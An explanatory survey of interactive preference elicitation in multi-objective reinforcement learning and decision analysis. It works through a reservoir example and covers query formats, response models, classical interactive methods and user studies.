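# Interactive Elicitation of User Preferences in Multi-Objective Learning

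## What problem does asking the user solve?

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error how to act when several goals conflict. The operator of a dammed lake, for instance, wants to store water for the irrigation season and keep the shores from flooding, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood. A learner can find many good compromises. Which one is best depends on the preferences of a person whom decision analysts call the decision maker and machine-learning researchers mostly call the user. Users can rarely write their preferences down as a formula, so interactive elicitation tries to learn them through queries, which are short questions to the user, most often about which of two options is better.

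### Policies, values and the Pareto front

A policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each situation the system may face. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns one number, the reward, after every action, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) replaces that number with a vector that holds one reward for each objective. A policy's value vector is its expected total reward in each objective, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

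Unlike single numbers, value vectors often cannot be ranked. One value vector dominates another when it is at least as high in every objective and strictly higher in at least one. Nobody who wants more of each objective would choose the dominated vector. The Pareto front consists of the value vectors that no policy can improve in one objective without loss in another. Training usually produces only an approximate front, which is a finite and imperfect set of policies.

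Suppose a learner has found four policies for the lake and scored each on irrigation and flood safety, in that order, with higher scores being better. The value vectors are (10, 2) for policy A, (8, 6) for B, (5, 8) for C and (1, 9) for D. No policy dominates another, so choosing one requires a utility function, which turns a value vector into a single number that is higher for what the user likes better. The simplest kind, a linear utility function, multiplies each value by a preference weight and adds the results. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so with two objectives only the weight w on irrigation is unknown, and flood safety gets 1 − w. Let the user's hidden weight w be 0.5.

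| Policy | Value vector | Utility for weight w | Utility at w = 0.5 | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | 2 + 8w | 6 | above 2/3 |
| B | (8, 6) | 6 + 2w | 7 | between 0.4 and 2/3 |
| C | (5, 8) | 8 − 3w | 6.5 | between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| D | (1, 9) | 9 − 8w | 5 | below 0.2 |

The last column comes from setting neighbouring utilities equal. D and C tie when 9 − 8w = 8 − 3w, so w = 0.2. C and B tie when 8 − 3w = 6 + 2w, so w = 0.4. B and A tie when 6 + 2w = 2 + 8w, so w = 2/3.

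Much of the theory assumes that preferences are linear, which is a strong assumption. It implies that an extra unit of flood safety is worth the same to the user at level 2 as at level 9. Many real preferences have thresholds. For example, a user might insist on at least 7 for flood safety and, once that is met, want as much irrigation as possible. If there were a fifth policy, E, with value vector (6, 7), it would be this user's best policy. But no linear weight would select it, because E beats B only when w is below 1/3 and beats C only when w is above 1/2.

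Randomising can sometimes repair this. Choosing between B and C with a fair coin at the outset gives an average value vector of (6.5, 7), which dominates E. Hayes and colleagues point out that a patient would probably object to a random choice between medicines, which raises the question of whether the utility function should apply to average rewards or to each outcome. A commuter with a relaxed employer can let early days make up for late ones, so one averages the rewards and then applies the utility function, as is done with a utility function over value vectors. A commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival cares about every trip, so one applies the utility function to each outcome and then averages. The two orders give the same policies for linear utilities but can give very different ones for nonlinear utilities.

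### Why not ask for the weights?

Users would find it hard to simply state w. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) takes it as well established in decision analysis that people find it extremely difficult to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) gives films as an example: people readily say that they prefer one film to another, but hardly anyone likes a film "0.4 much". Such scores also change with mood.

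But even a user with perfect introspection would have trouble choosing weights, because a weight's meaning depends on the units. Each weight is the amount that one unit of its objective adds to utility. Suppose an engineer records irrigation in units ten times as large, so that A scores 1 on it instead of 10, B scores 0.8, and so on, while the lake itself stays the same. A user who sticks to "half and half" now gets utilities of 1.5 for A, 3.4 for B, 4.25 for C and 4.55 for D, and the system picks D, which ranked last for this user in the old units. To express the old preference in the new units, the user would have to raise the weight on irrigation to 10/11, or about 0.91.

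At most, the user has a willingness to trade one objective for another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to compensate for a lesser achievement on another. In the original units, w = 0.5 means that one unit of flood safety makes up for one unit of irrigation, and w = 2/3 means that it takes two. But people who are asked for a weight tend to interpret it differently. *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018) reports that the most common mistake in eliciting weights is to treat them as "direct importance".

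Analysts often rescale each objective so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 100. An objective on which the options differ more must then get a larger weight. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges in experiments and found that subjects adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking and found that weights changed with the range, though still too little, when the method made subjects compare gains across attributes, but not when subjects gave plain importance ratings. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none. Direct ratings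 scored 0.12, swing weights (which rate the jump from worst to best on each attribute) scored 0.62, and explicit trade-offs scored 0.63 to 0.78.

The harm from failing to adjust weights to the range of each attribute depends on the case. In an example Monat constructed to make the error visible, a car buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900, and the most expensive, the Accord, is the best on everything else. If each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 10 and the weights stay the same, the cheapest car, the Cavalier, beats the Accord by 7.0 points to 3.0 because it costs $200 less. Full adjustment for the ranges cuts the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord wins easily. With the partial adjustment that Fischer found for swing weights, price keeps a weight of 0.507 and the Cavalier still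 wins narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat concedes that in many decisions poor adjustment doesn't change the final choice.

Unlike the car buyer, who can read the price tags, a user who states weights before any learning does not know which trade-offs the environment allows. Outcomes can also jump as the weights change. In the lake example, raising w from 0.45 to 0.65 changes nothing because B remains the best policy, but raising it to 0.67 makes A the best policy, which adds 2 units of irrigation and removes 4 of flood safety. Hayes and colleagues criticize the usual practice of tuning a single reward function by hand for the same reason. They point out that doubling the reward for power output does not double the power, and that the engineer ends up guessing both what the user wants and how the system will respond. They cite the control of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and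 smoothly. An early study with one combined reward reached acceptable results, and a later study that tried several utility functions found better policies.

### Two answers can settle the choice

Comparing whole policies avoids the problem of units, because the user looks at outcomes and never sees a weight. Suppose the system shows the user B and C. The user prefers B, so 6 + 2w is greater than 8 − 3w, which means w is above 0.4. The system then shows B and A, and the user prefers B again, so w is below 2/3. B is the best policy for every weight between 0.4 and 2/3, so the system doesn't need to ask about D.

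The system still cannot tell a weight of 0.41 from one of 0.66. Even truthful answers on all six possible pairs would only narrow w to between 0.4375, because the user prefers A to D, and about 0.545, because the user prefers C to A. Finding the best policy is therefore easier than learning the utility function, and most methods sensibly settle for it. Regan and Boutilier build on earlier findings that people can often make optimal or near-optimal decisions with a quite imprecise utility function, and show that the same holds for policies. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) aim to find the user's best policy in as few comparisons as possible. The exact weights cannot be learned in their setting anyway, because the user cannot tell apart two policies of nearly equal utility.

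The system can stop asking even earlier if it tolerates a small loss. The selection loss is the difference in true utility between the best achievable policy and the one chosen. For the user with w = 0.5, it is 0.5 if the system chooses C and 1 if it chooses A. The system can calculate the largest possible loss from each choice even though w is unknown. Before any questions, the largest possible loss from B is 3, which occurs if the user cares only about flood safety and would get 9 from D instead of 6 from B. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses this kind of bound in a stopping rule, where the system keeps asking until the largest possible loss is acceptable or the burden of further questions outweighs their benefit.

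A system that aims only to find the best policy gets an answer that holds only for a particular set of policies. If further training produces a policy with value vector (9, 4.5), that policy will be the best one for weights between 0.6 and about 0.71. The interval from 0.4 to 2/3 then no longer determines which policy is best, and the system has to ask the user again.

### When answers are only probably right

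All of this took the user's answers as truthful. People misread, hesitate and change their minds, particularly when two options are close, so most methods include a response model: an assumed probability of each answer, given the utilities of the options shown. The most common choice is the logistic or Bradley–Terry model, under which

P(user prefers B to C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(B) − u(C)])).

Only the difference in utility matters. The positive number β sets how consistent the user is. When β is near zero, the user answers almost at random, and as β grows, the user almost always names the better option. With β = 1, the user in the example prefers B to C with probability 0.62 and B to A with probability 0.73. If the two answers are independent, the probability that both are right is about 0.46, compared with about 0.92 when β = 5. The two-question solution therefore depends heavily on how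 reliable the user is.

In this model, doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers alone are not enough to tell strong preferences from careful answering. This ambiguity doesn't matter for choosing a policy, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change which policy has the highest utility.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical alternative to Bradley–Terry, the Thurstone–Mosteller or probit model, which uses Gaussian noise instead of a logistic curve. In the version Zintgraf and colleagues use, the user perceives each option's utility with an independent error of standard deviation σ and picks whichever seems higher. The probability of preferring B to C is then Φ([u(B) − u(C)] / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative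 normal distribution and √2 appears because the comparison involves two errors. Shao and colleagues use a model without probabilities, in which the user answers correctly whenever the difference in utility exceeds a fixed threshold and otherwise calls the two policies indistinguishable. With a probabilistic response model, a system can combine all the answers so far into a posterior, a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions.

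### Before, after or during learning

A system can query the user at three points. If it asks before it learns any policy, it needs to train only one, for the utility function it has inferred. Hayes and colleagues use the term "known utility function scenario" for cases where the utility function is available from the start. The drawback of asking first is that the user has to judge trade-offs that may not exist.

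If the system asks after learning, it first builds an approximate front and then helps the user choose from it, which is the decision support scenario. Zintgraf and colleagues, who work on this selection phase, show users only achievable options, on the grounds that unachievable ones could bias the answers, raise unrealistic hopes and waste questions. The drawback is that the system must learn a whole set of policies, most of which this user will never want.

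*Interactive* decision support queries the user during learning, so that early answers can steer training towards the part of the Pareto front where the user's best policy probably lies. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues for this approach because exploring an entire front to pick one point is inefficient. However, it also means asking about policies that are still poor or whose values are still uncertain, and experiments are needed to determine whether the saving outweighs this drawback.

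### When the rewards are unknown too

In the lake example, the environment reports irrigation and flood safety separately, and only the trade-off between them is missing. This is the main case in research on elicitation. Shao's group and Zintgraf's both study it, and *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) studies it for bandits, problems in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and must estimate their average rewards from the rewards it observes. The user's utility is again a weighted sum with hidden weights. When utility is linear, the user's answers have to determine only one number for two objectives, and k − 1 numbers for k objectives.

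When a system cannot measure an objective, people have to supply the rewards as well. A car, for example, can measure its speed but not how comfortable its passengers feel. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show a human teacher two short stretches of behaviour and a set of weights, and ask which stretch is better under those weights. From the answers they fit a reward function for every objective, using the Bradley–Terry model. Here the weights are given and the rewards are unknown, the reverse of the main case. Drago and colleagues object that this asks a lot of the teacher, who must both combine the objectives and put quantities on them. Their expert instead sees two stretches of behaviour and may prefer either one, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. Such answers carry less information,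 and in their analysis comparisons identify the combined utility but not the separate objectives. In *LEMUR* (2026), the objectives come from several teachers whose preferences conflict, and the system learns a separate reward model for each teacher without ever observing the true rewards. In all three, the unknowns are entire functions of what the system does in each situation, so learning them takes many more comparisons than the handful that would fix a weight in the main case.

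## What did decision analysis contribute before reinforcement learning?

Operations researchers began to build interactive methods for conflicting objectives in the early 1970s. They worked on problems such as production planning, where formulas give the exact value of every option and only the user's trade-off is unknown. Nearly all their methods repeat a loop in which the system computes an option, the user reacts to it, and the system uses the reaction to compute another. The methods differ mainly in the kind of reaction they require, and this difference mattered a good deal to users.

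### Local trade-offs as a search direction

In 1972 Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg published *An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization*, which they illustrated with the running of an academic department. Their method assumes that the user has a smooth, concave utility function but cannot write it down. (Under a concave function, a mixture of two options is worth at least the average of their utilities.) The system asks the user for the function's slope at one point, uses the answer to move toward higher utility, and repeats the process at the next point.

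*On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) describes the steps. Starting from the current option, the user states how much of one chosen objective would exactly make up for losing a unit of each other objective. These exchange rates, the marginal rates of substitution, give the direction in which utility rises fastest. The system then assumes the rates hold everywhere, which makes utility linear, and finds the option that maximises it. It shows the user several options on the straight line from the current option to the new one, and the user's favourite becomes the start of the next round. The search ends when the best option under the linear utility is the current one, or when the user chooses to stop.

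The four lake policies can illustrate this if the system may choose between them at random, so that averages of their value vectors also count as options. Suppose a user's utility is the square root of irrigation times flood safety. At D, with value vector (1, 9), this user would give up a unit of flood safety for 1/9 of a unit of irrigation, so the solution to the linear problem is A. Of five evenly spaced options from D to A, the user prefers (5.5, 5.5), a fair coin toss between the two policies. The exchange rate there is one for one, and the solution to the linear problem is B. The user then moves to B, where a unit of flood safety is worth 4/3 units of irrigation. The solution is B again, so the search stops at the best option for this user.

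On the way, the user chose a coin toss that B beats on both objectives. Miettinen counts such dominated options as a drawback, but a bigger one is that the questions are hard to answer. In one of Miettinen's examples, a politician must say what rise in unemployment would exactly compensate for a 1% fall in inflation. People also overlook very small changes, so they can compare only fairly large ones, which gives a rough estimate of the slope. However, Miettinen reports an analysis by Dyer in which, under certain assumptions, the method still converged with inconsistent answers, only more slowly.

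Wallenius tested the method in a 1975 laboratory experiment, reported in *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*. Business students and managers planned production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company. They also used trial and error and the step method (STEM), in which users say which objectives may get worse and by how much. Miettinen cites the experiment as evidence that people struggle to state marginal rates.

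### Comparisons that cut the space of weights

Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, asked less of the user. They assumed that the user's utility is implicitly linear, or more generally concave, and asked yes-or-no questions about whether the user liked particular trade-offs. In 1983 they extended the method to a broader class of nonlinear utilities in *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method*. According to Miettinen, the user mostly compares whole options in this later version.

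When objectives and constraints are all linear, the achievable value vectors form a shape with flat sides and corners. The system picks some weights, finds the corner that scores best under them, and asks the user to compare it with each neighbouring corner on the Pareto front. Every answer rules out the weights that contradict it, and the system picks new weights from those that remain. The search ends when the user prefers no neighbour to the current corner.

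Suppose the system starts the lake example at w = 0.9, where A is best, and the user's hidden weight is again 0.5. A's only neighbour is B, and the user prefers B, so w must be below 2/3. The system tries the middle of that range, w = 1/3, and gets C. The user prefers B to C and C to D, so w lies between 0.4 and 2/3. The middle of this range gives B, which the user already prefers to both its neighbours, so the search ends after three comparisons.

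Contradictory answers can rule out every possible set of weights. The system then drops the oldest constraints until some weights become possible again. This is crude, because the old answers may have been right, but it lets users recover from early mistakes. More seriously, the method visits only corners, so a user whose favourite lies on a flat side will never see it.

In a 1987 comparison by Buchanan and Daellenbach, the Zionts-Wallenius method came last of four. According to Miettinen, users had no trouble understanding or operating it, but they felt at its mercy. In the best performer, a procedure by Steuer and Choo, users picked a favourite from six options in each round. In *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm* (2004), Kaliszewski and Zionts later wrote that some theoretical constructs in academic models are unnecessary, and recommended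 learning from how people actually decide.

### Targets instead of trade-offs

In *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, Wierzbicki (1979) doubted that individual users think in terms of a utility function. For example, a shopper goes out to buy milk, sugar, bread and a shirt, and perhaps a toy if there is money left. Wierzbicki took this as a sign that people think in terms of goals and try to improve on them once they are within reach. In the reference point method, the user therefore states a desired level for each objective, whether or not it is achievable. The system returns a matching Pareto-optimal option, and the user either accepts it or changes the target.

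To find the matching option, the system minimises an achievement scalarizing function. Wierzbicki's 1979 paper uses squared distances, but Miettinen gives another version that is easier to work by hand. For objectives where more is better, with reference point r and value vector v, it is

s(v) = maxᵢ λᵢ(rᵢ − vᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ λᵢ(rᵢ − vᵢ).

Each difference rᵢ − vᵢ is the shortfall on one objective. The positive numbers λᵢ put the objectives on comparable scales, and ρ is a small positive number. The first term makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. The second term breaks ties and keeps dominated options from being chosen.

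The lake user who needs at least 7 for flood safety has E as their best policy. Suppose they refuse random choices between policies and ask for (7, 8). With both λs equal to 1 and ρ close to 0, the shortfalls are as follows.

| Policy | Value vector | Irrigation shortfall | Flood-safety shortfall | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) | −3 | 6 | 6 |
| B | (8, 6) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | (5, 8) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
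| D | (1, 9) | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| E | (6, 7) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The system returns E, which no linear weights would select. It also returns E for a more modest target of (5, 6), which E exceeds by 1 on each objective. Wierzbicki's procedure also shows the user nearby options. The system lowers the target on one objective at a time, by the distance between the target and the option it found, which is about 1.4 for the target (7, 8). Lowering the irrigation target gives C, and lowering the flood safety target gives B.

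The λs resemble preference weights, and the result for any one target depends on them. But the user can reach other Pareto-optimal options by moving the target, so poorly chosen λs mostly add extra rounds. Miettinen points out that the method has no clear strategy for reaching a final choice, and that an undecided user may take a long time. Wierzbicki proved that the gap between target and option shrinks to zero if the user's moves obey certain limits and the achievable set is convex. He thought that asking whether the end point maximises anyone's utility would "only confuse the issue".

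In NIMBUS, a later system by Miettinen and Mäkelä, the user sorts the objectives into up to five classes according to how each should change from the current option. By sorting the objectives and saying how far each may move, the user in effect sets a new reference point.

### Learning before deciding

Wierzbicki also divided the session in two. At first the user may move the target as often as they like without any move counting as a step. Once the user is ready for "real bargaining", each new target has to stay within limits set by the previous options and move some way towards the front. Decision analysts now distinguish a learning phase, in which users discover what is possible, from a decision phase, in which they refine a choice. A lake operator might begin by asking for 9 on both objectives, find that each of the five policies falls at least 3 short on one of them, and need to revise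 the request.

The distinction causes problems for any system that fits one fixed utility function to all the answers. What a user says before understanding the options may conflict with what they say afterwards, even if both answers are sincere, and the first options shown may act as anchors. Zionts and Wallenius's practice of dropping the oldest constraints happens to suit a user who is still learning. STEM suits such a user less well, because a user cannot withdraw a restriction once it is in place.

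### Steering a population of solutions

Evolutionary algorithms brought these ideas to problems without convenient formulas. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, creates new ones by recombining and altering them, and keeps the better ones for the next generation. With several objectives, selection normally depends on dominance and on how well the candidates spread along the front. An interactive version periodically asks the user to compare candidates, fits a utility function to the answers, and favours candidates that score well on it.

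In 2003 Phelps and Köksalan fitted a weighted sum in this way. Later researchers fitted polynomials, support vector machines and other flexible models. Li, Lai and Yao (2022), in *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*, used a neural network of a type search engines use to rank results. Their system has one module that collects comparisons and trains the network, one that translates the learned preferences into a form the search can use, and one that searches. The second module allows the same preference learner to work with different evolutionary algorithms. Li and colleagues combined the learner with three such algorithms and tested the combinations on 48 benchmark problems with up to 10 objectives.

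With a neural network, users have little idea why the search went where it did. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the network with a single decision tree that users can read. The tree divides the space of value vectors into boxes by thresholds on one objective at a time. For each possible threshold, the system counts the comparisons in which the winner lies above it and the loser below, subtracts those with the reverse pattern, and divides by the number of comparisons. It then chooses the threshold with the largest absolute score.

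Suppose a lake user compares three policies and prefers B to A, B to C and C to A. An irrigation threshold of 9 separates A from B and C, which were both preferred to it, so the threshold scores 2/3. A threshold of 6.5 separates C from A and B. It scores 0 because C lost to B but beat A, which puts one winner on each side. The system therefore splits at 9first, discards the two comparisons with A that this split explains, and uses the remaining comparison, between B and C, to split at 6.5. The preferred box contains policies with irrigation between 6.5 and 9.

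The system then uses the probit response model to estimate each box's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate. When choosing the next query, it favours pairs whose better member has a high expected utility, and pairs within the best box whose comparison would help divide it further. The search still ranks candidates by dominance first, then uses the tree to break ties, and considers diversity last. The system also keeps an archive of candidates from the whole front in case the user's preferences shift.

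Quadt and colleagues ran 50 simulated users on each benchmark problem. The problems had two to five objectives, and each user answered four rounds of questions, with as many questions per round as there were objectives. None of the users had a linear utility, which makes this a harder test than most. The method was compared with DT-EMOA, an older tree-based method, and with one that models utility using a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function. The table shows median changes relative to the same evolutionary algorithm without questions.

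| Method | Average of population, 4 objectives | Best member, 4 objectives | Average of population, 5 objectives | Best member, 5 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tree method | 41% better | 7% worse | 34% better | 22% worse |
| Gaussian process | 48% better | 76% worse | 53% better | 109% worse |
| DT-EMOA | 43% better | 131% worse | 43% better | 184% worse |

The new method narrows its search more cautiously than its rivals, so its population is slightly worse on average but much more likely to include a solution close to the user's favourite. With two objectives, it did about as well as the Gaussian process. However, asking the user no questions gave the best single solution. That solution is part of a population spread over the whole front, which has 128 members when there are five objectives, and a real user would still have to find it among them.

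The tree also needs careful reading, because its rules can reflect what is achievable as well as what the user likes. In a car-design problem where the goal was to minimise cabin intrusion, deceleration in a crash, and weight, 12 questions led to a small region around the simulated user's favourite. According to the tree, the best cars have cabin intrusion below 0.07 metres, limited deceleration, and a weight of at least 1,676 kg. The user would prefer a lighter car if all else were equal, but the extra weight reduces intrusion and deceleration.

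### What transfers to reinforcement learning

The interactive loop carries over to reinforcement learning almost unchanged, and Li and Guo's human-in-the-loop method applies it to training policies. The types of question also carry over, because users can compare value vectors or set targets for them whether the vectors describe production plans or policies. So do the stopping rules, which end the process when the user accepts the current option, prefers none of its neighbours, or has exchange rates between objectives that match those on the front.

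Much of the computation in decision analysis does not carry over to reinforcement learning. With linear weights, a system can add up the weighted rewards and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. An achievement function depends on the largest shortfall in the totals, which is not a sum of rewards over time, so the system needs a specialised algorithm or has to pick from policies it already has.

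Training is also a slow way to produce an option. Mixing two trained policies takes almost no computation, but a new corner requires another training run. In linear programming, a system can list the neighbours of a corner exactly, while a reinforcement learner has only the policies it has found. If training has missed B, then C looks like the neighbour of A, and the lake user with w = 0.5 prefers C to both A and D. The search stops at C with a selection loss of 0.5 and no sign of the error.

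The evolutionary experiments show how many candidates a search could have to evaluate. In some of their two-objective tests, Quadt and colleagues asked only eight questions in total but ran 1,400 generations with a population of 32, which comes to about 45,000 candidates. This is practical with benchmark formulas because they are quick to compute. If evaluating one policy took a minute, the same search would take a month, not counting training. Each interaction might also carry a risk, because a learner that explores on a real lake can cause a flood. Classical methods saved the user's time and could mostly ignore the time and risk involved in trying options out.

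Miettinen's survey assumes that the outcome of every option is certain, but a policy's value vector is estimated by averaging a limited number of trial runs. Suppose the total reward on each lake objective varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 5, and the system averages 100 runs per policy. For the user with w = 0.5, B is truly better than C by 0.5, but the estimated difference also has a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimates shown to the user would therefore rank C above B about one time in six. The user would be right to prefer C given those estimates, so the system could learn something correct about w and still choose the wrong policy.

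A policy is also harder to inspect than a car design or a production plan, because it prescribes an action for every possible situation. Two policies can have the same flood-safety score even if one floods the shore slightly every spring and the other floods it badly once in twenty years. In the 1979 paper, Wierzbicki warned of a related problem, that users may care about things the model leaves out, and proposed targets that are whole curves over time or whole probability distributions. A lake operator could draw the desired water level over the year, or the acceptable chance of a flood of each size, and compare either with what a policy does in simulation.

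## What should the user be asked?

A user can judge a policy only by what the system shows of it, which might be a row of numbers, a recording of one run, or several runs with their probabilities. Ranking ten policies takes the user more effort than choosing between two, but it gives the system more to learn from.

| Format | What the user sees | What an answer reveals | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
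| Score | One option | Its utility on some scale | The scale drifts with mood |
| Stated weights | Names of the objectives | A whole linear utility function | Users state importance and ignore units |
| Ranking of objectives | Names of the objectives | Which objective comes first | No rate of exchange between them |
| Pair of value vectors | Two rows of numbers | The better trade-off | Similar numbers can hide different behaviour |
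| Pair of trajectories | Two recorded runs | The better run | A run may not be typical of its policy |
| Pair of policies | Two lists of actions for every situation | The better policy | Hardly anyone can read the lists |
| Ranking of options | Several options | Their full order | Effort grows with the list |
| Clusters | Several options | A favourite and rough groups | Order within a group stays unknown |

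### Scores and priorities

One compromise between scores and comparisons is to show the user two options and ask how strongly they prefer one of them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compared this scale feedback with plain comparisons that also allowed the answer "About Equal". Users found the plain comparisons slightly but consistently easier. The paper concludes that scale feedback does better quantitatively, although the rewards users obtained with the two formats did not differ significantly. Zintgraf and colleagues chose not to ask about strength of preference because they thought the risk of assuming the wrong scale was too high.

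A user's ranking of the objectives often needs a numerical threshold to capture what they want. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a lexicographic order, in which a lower objective counts only when two options tie on every higher one. A lake user who puts flood safety first would therefore get policy D, which gives up 4 units of irrigation compared with C for 1 unit of safety, and few users would mean that. The usual fix is a threshold beyond which more of an objective no longer counts. With a threshold of 7 on flood safety, C, D and E tie, and E wins on irrigation, which is the right result for a user who insists on at least 7. Without a threshold, and with linear utility, "flood safety matters more" means only that w is below 0.5, so B, C and D all remain possible.

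A system can also ask about one objective at a time. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the user looks at several designs and picks a favourite for each objective. This helps when no sensor can measure an objective such as comfort. The answers help find the Pareto front, but they don't show which trade-off on it the user prefers.

### Pairs, rankings and clusters

Zintgraf and colleagues compared several ways for users to order options whose value vectors the system already has. Every session starts with two options, and in each round the system uses a Gaussian process model of utility to pick one more. In the pairwise format, the user compares the new option with the winner of the last round. In the ranking format, the user inserts it into a complete ordered list. In clustering, the user names one favourite and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad.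 In a mixed format called top-rank, the user orders the best few and leaves the others in one group.

The next table shows what each format yields when the lake user with w = 0.5 answers questions about policies A to D without error.

| Format | Answer | Comparisons recorded | Possible values of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | B beats C, then A, then D | 3 | 0.4 to 0.667 |
| Ranking | B, C, A, D | 3 | 0.4375 to 0.545 |
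| Clustering | B best, A and C good, D bad | 4 | 0.4375 to 0.667 |
| Top-rank, best two | B, C, then A and D together | 3 | 0.4 to 0.545 |

The system needs to record only neighbouring pairs in the ranking, because the rest of the order follows from them. All four formats identify B as the favourite, so the extra precision is useful only if training finds a new policy. For example, a policy with value vector (9, 4.5) is the favourite only if the weight is at least 0.6, which the ranking has already ruled out but the pairwise answers have not.

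To measure the benefit, Zintgraf and colleagues simulated users with five objectives and nonlinear utilities. Each utility was a weighted sum of curves, each either a cubic or a staircase of smooth steps. They averaged 100 runs at each of two noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Pairwise queries improved utility more slowly than the other three formats and led to lower utility, especially at the higher noise level. Full ranking generally did best, but its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant at the higher noise level.

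The simulation may overstate how well ranking works. Simulated users sorted the entire list again in every round, with fresh errors each time, and the system kept old answers even when new ones contradicted them, so the errors averaged out. A person who only inserts a new policy into an existing list doesn't compare the old ones again, so their earlier errors don't average out this way. The simulation formed clusters with K-means, a standard grouping algorithm that the authors call a somewhat arbitrary stand-in for human grouping.

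The same experiments showed that the system can answer some questions without asking the user. Anyone who wants more of every objective will prefer any real option to an imaginary one with the worst value on each objective, and will prefer an imaginary one with the best value on each to any real option. Adding these virtual comparisons improved the results. Starting from a guess that utility is linear with equal weights also helped, provided the system dropped the guess after five queries. Keeping it throughout eventually gave worse results than never using it.

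In the human test, 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. They answered on behalf of a fictional person whose preferences the researchers described in words, so the researchers knew the true utility. Each participant had one minute per format and answered about 15 pairwise queries, or 8 to 10 of the ranking or clustering queries. The three formats led to similar utility, although ranking had an advantage in the simulation.

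Participants did feel differently about the different formats. They most often put ranking first as a tool for making decisions, although slightly more of them found it too much effort. They most often felt that the algorithm understood them when they answered pairwise queries. Clustering was the least popular, though the researchers had expected it to be the easiest. They suggest that people liked ranking because it gave them more control and kept earlier options in view.

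The real application was traffic control in one of Amsterdam's busiest areas. The researchers simulated two rush hours under 256 settings, with 10 runs of each, and measured 11 objectives based on delays and queue lengths. Removing dominated settings left 75. Two experts from the city then searched for their favourite in both formats and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
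|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise | 22 queries in 4 min 6 s | 20 queries in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking | 8 queries in 1 min 43 s | 12 queries in 6 min 14 s |

Both experts needed about half as many ranking queries as pairwise queries, and they preferred ranking because it made options easier to compare. The times are less informative because each expert was slower in whichever format came first. Both experts chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise queries, so the format must have changed at least one expert's final choice. We can't tell which choice was better because we don't know the experts' true utilities.

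*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives users still more control by letting them set a target and a strict limit for each objective. In planning internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, for instance, a clinician may aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour but refuse any plan that covers less than 90%. The system shows a few plans, and the clinician moves one bound in response. This resembles Wierzbicki's reference points, but the system treats each stated bound as a noisy observation and also learns preference weights. It learns the weights by treating each move as a ranking of the plans shown, with those closest to the new bound at the top. It would therefore misinterpret a move that the clinician made only to explore other plans.

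Chen and colleagues also look for good plans outside the user's bounds, to reassure users that they have not missed anything. They tested the method on three real patient cases and in a user study on choosing AI-generated images for magazine covers. They report significant gains in efficiency and in users' confidence, though greater confidence does not show that users made the right choice.

### From numbers to behaviour

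A user's ordering of value vectors cannot capture what the vectors leave out. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) points out that policies with similar value vectors can behave very differently, and proposes an automatic check that flags such pairs for a person to inspect. Adding objectives would capture some of the missing detail, but Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, warn that even three or four can overwhelm people, and cite evidence of a limit on how many anyone can consider at once. The Amsterdam experts had 11 objectives. Osika and colleagues add that when outcomes are random, the user may need to see their probability distribution and not just the average.

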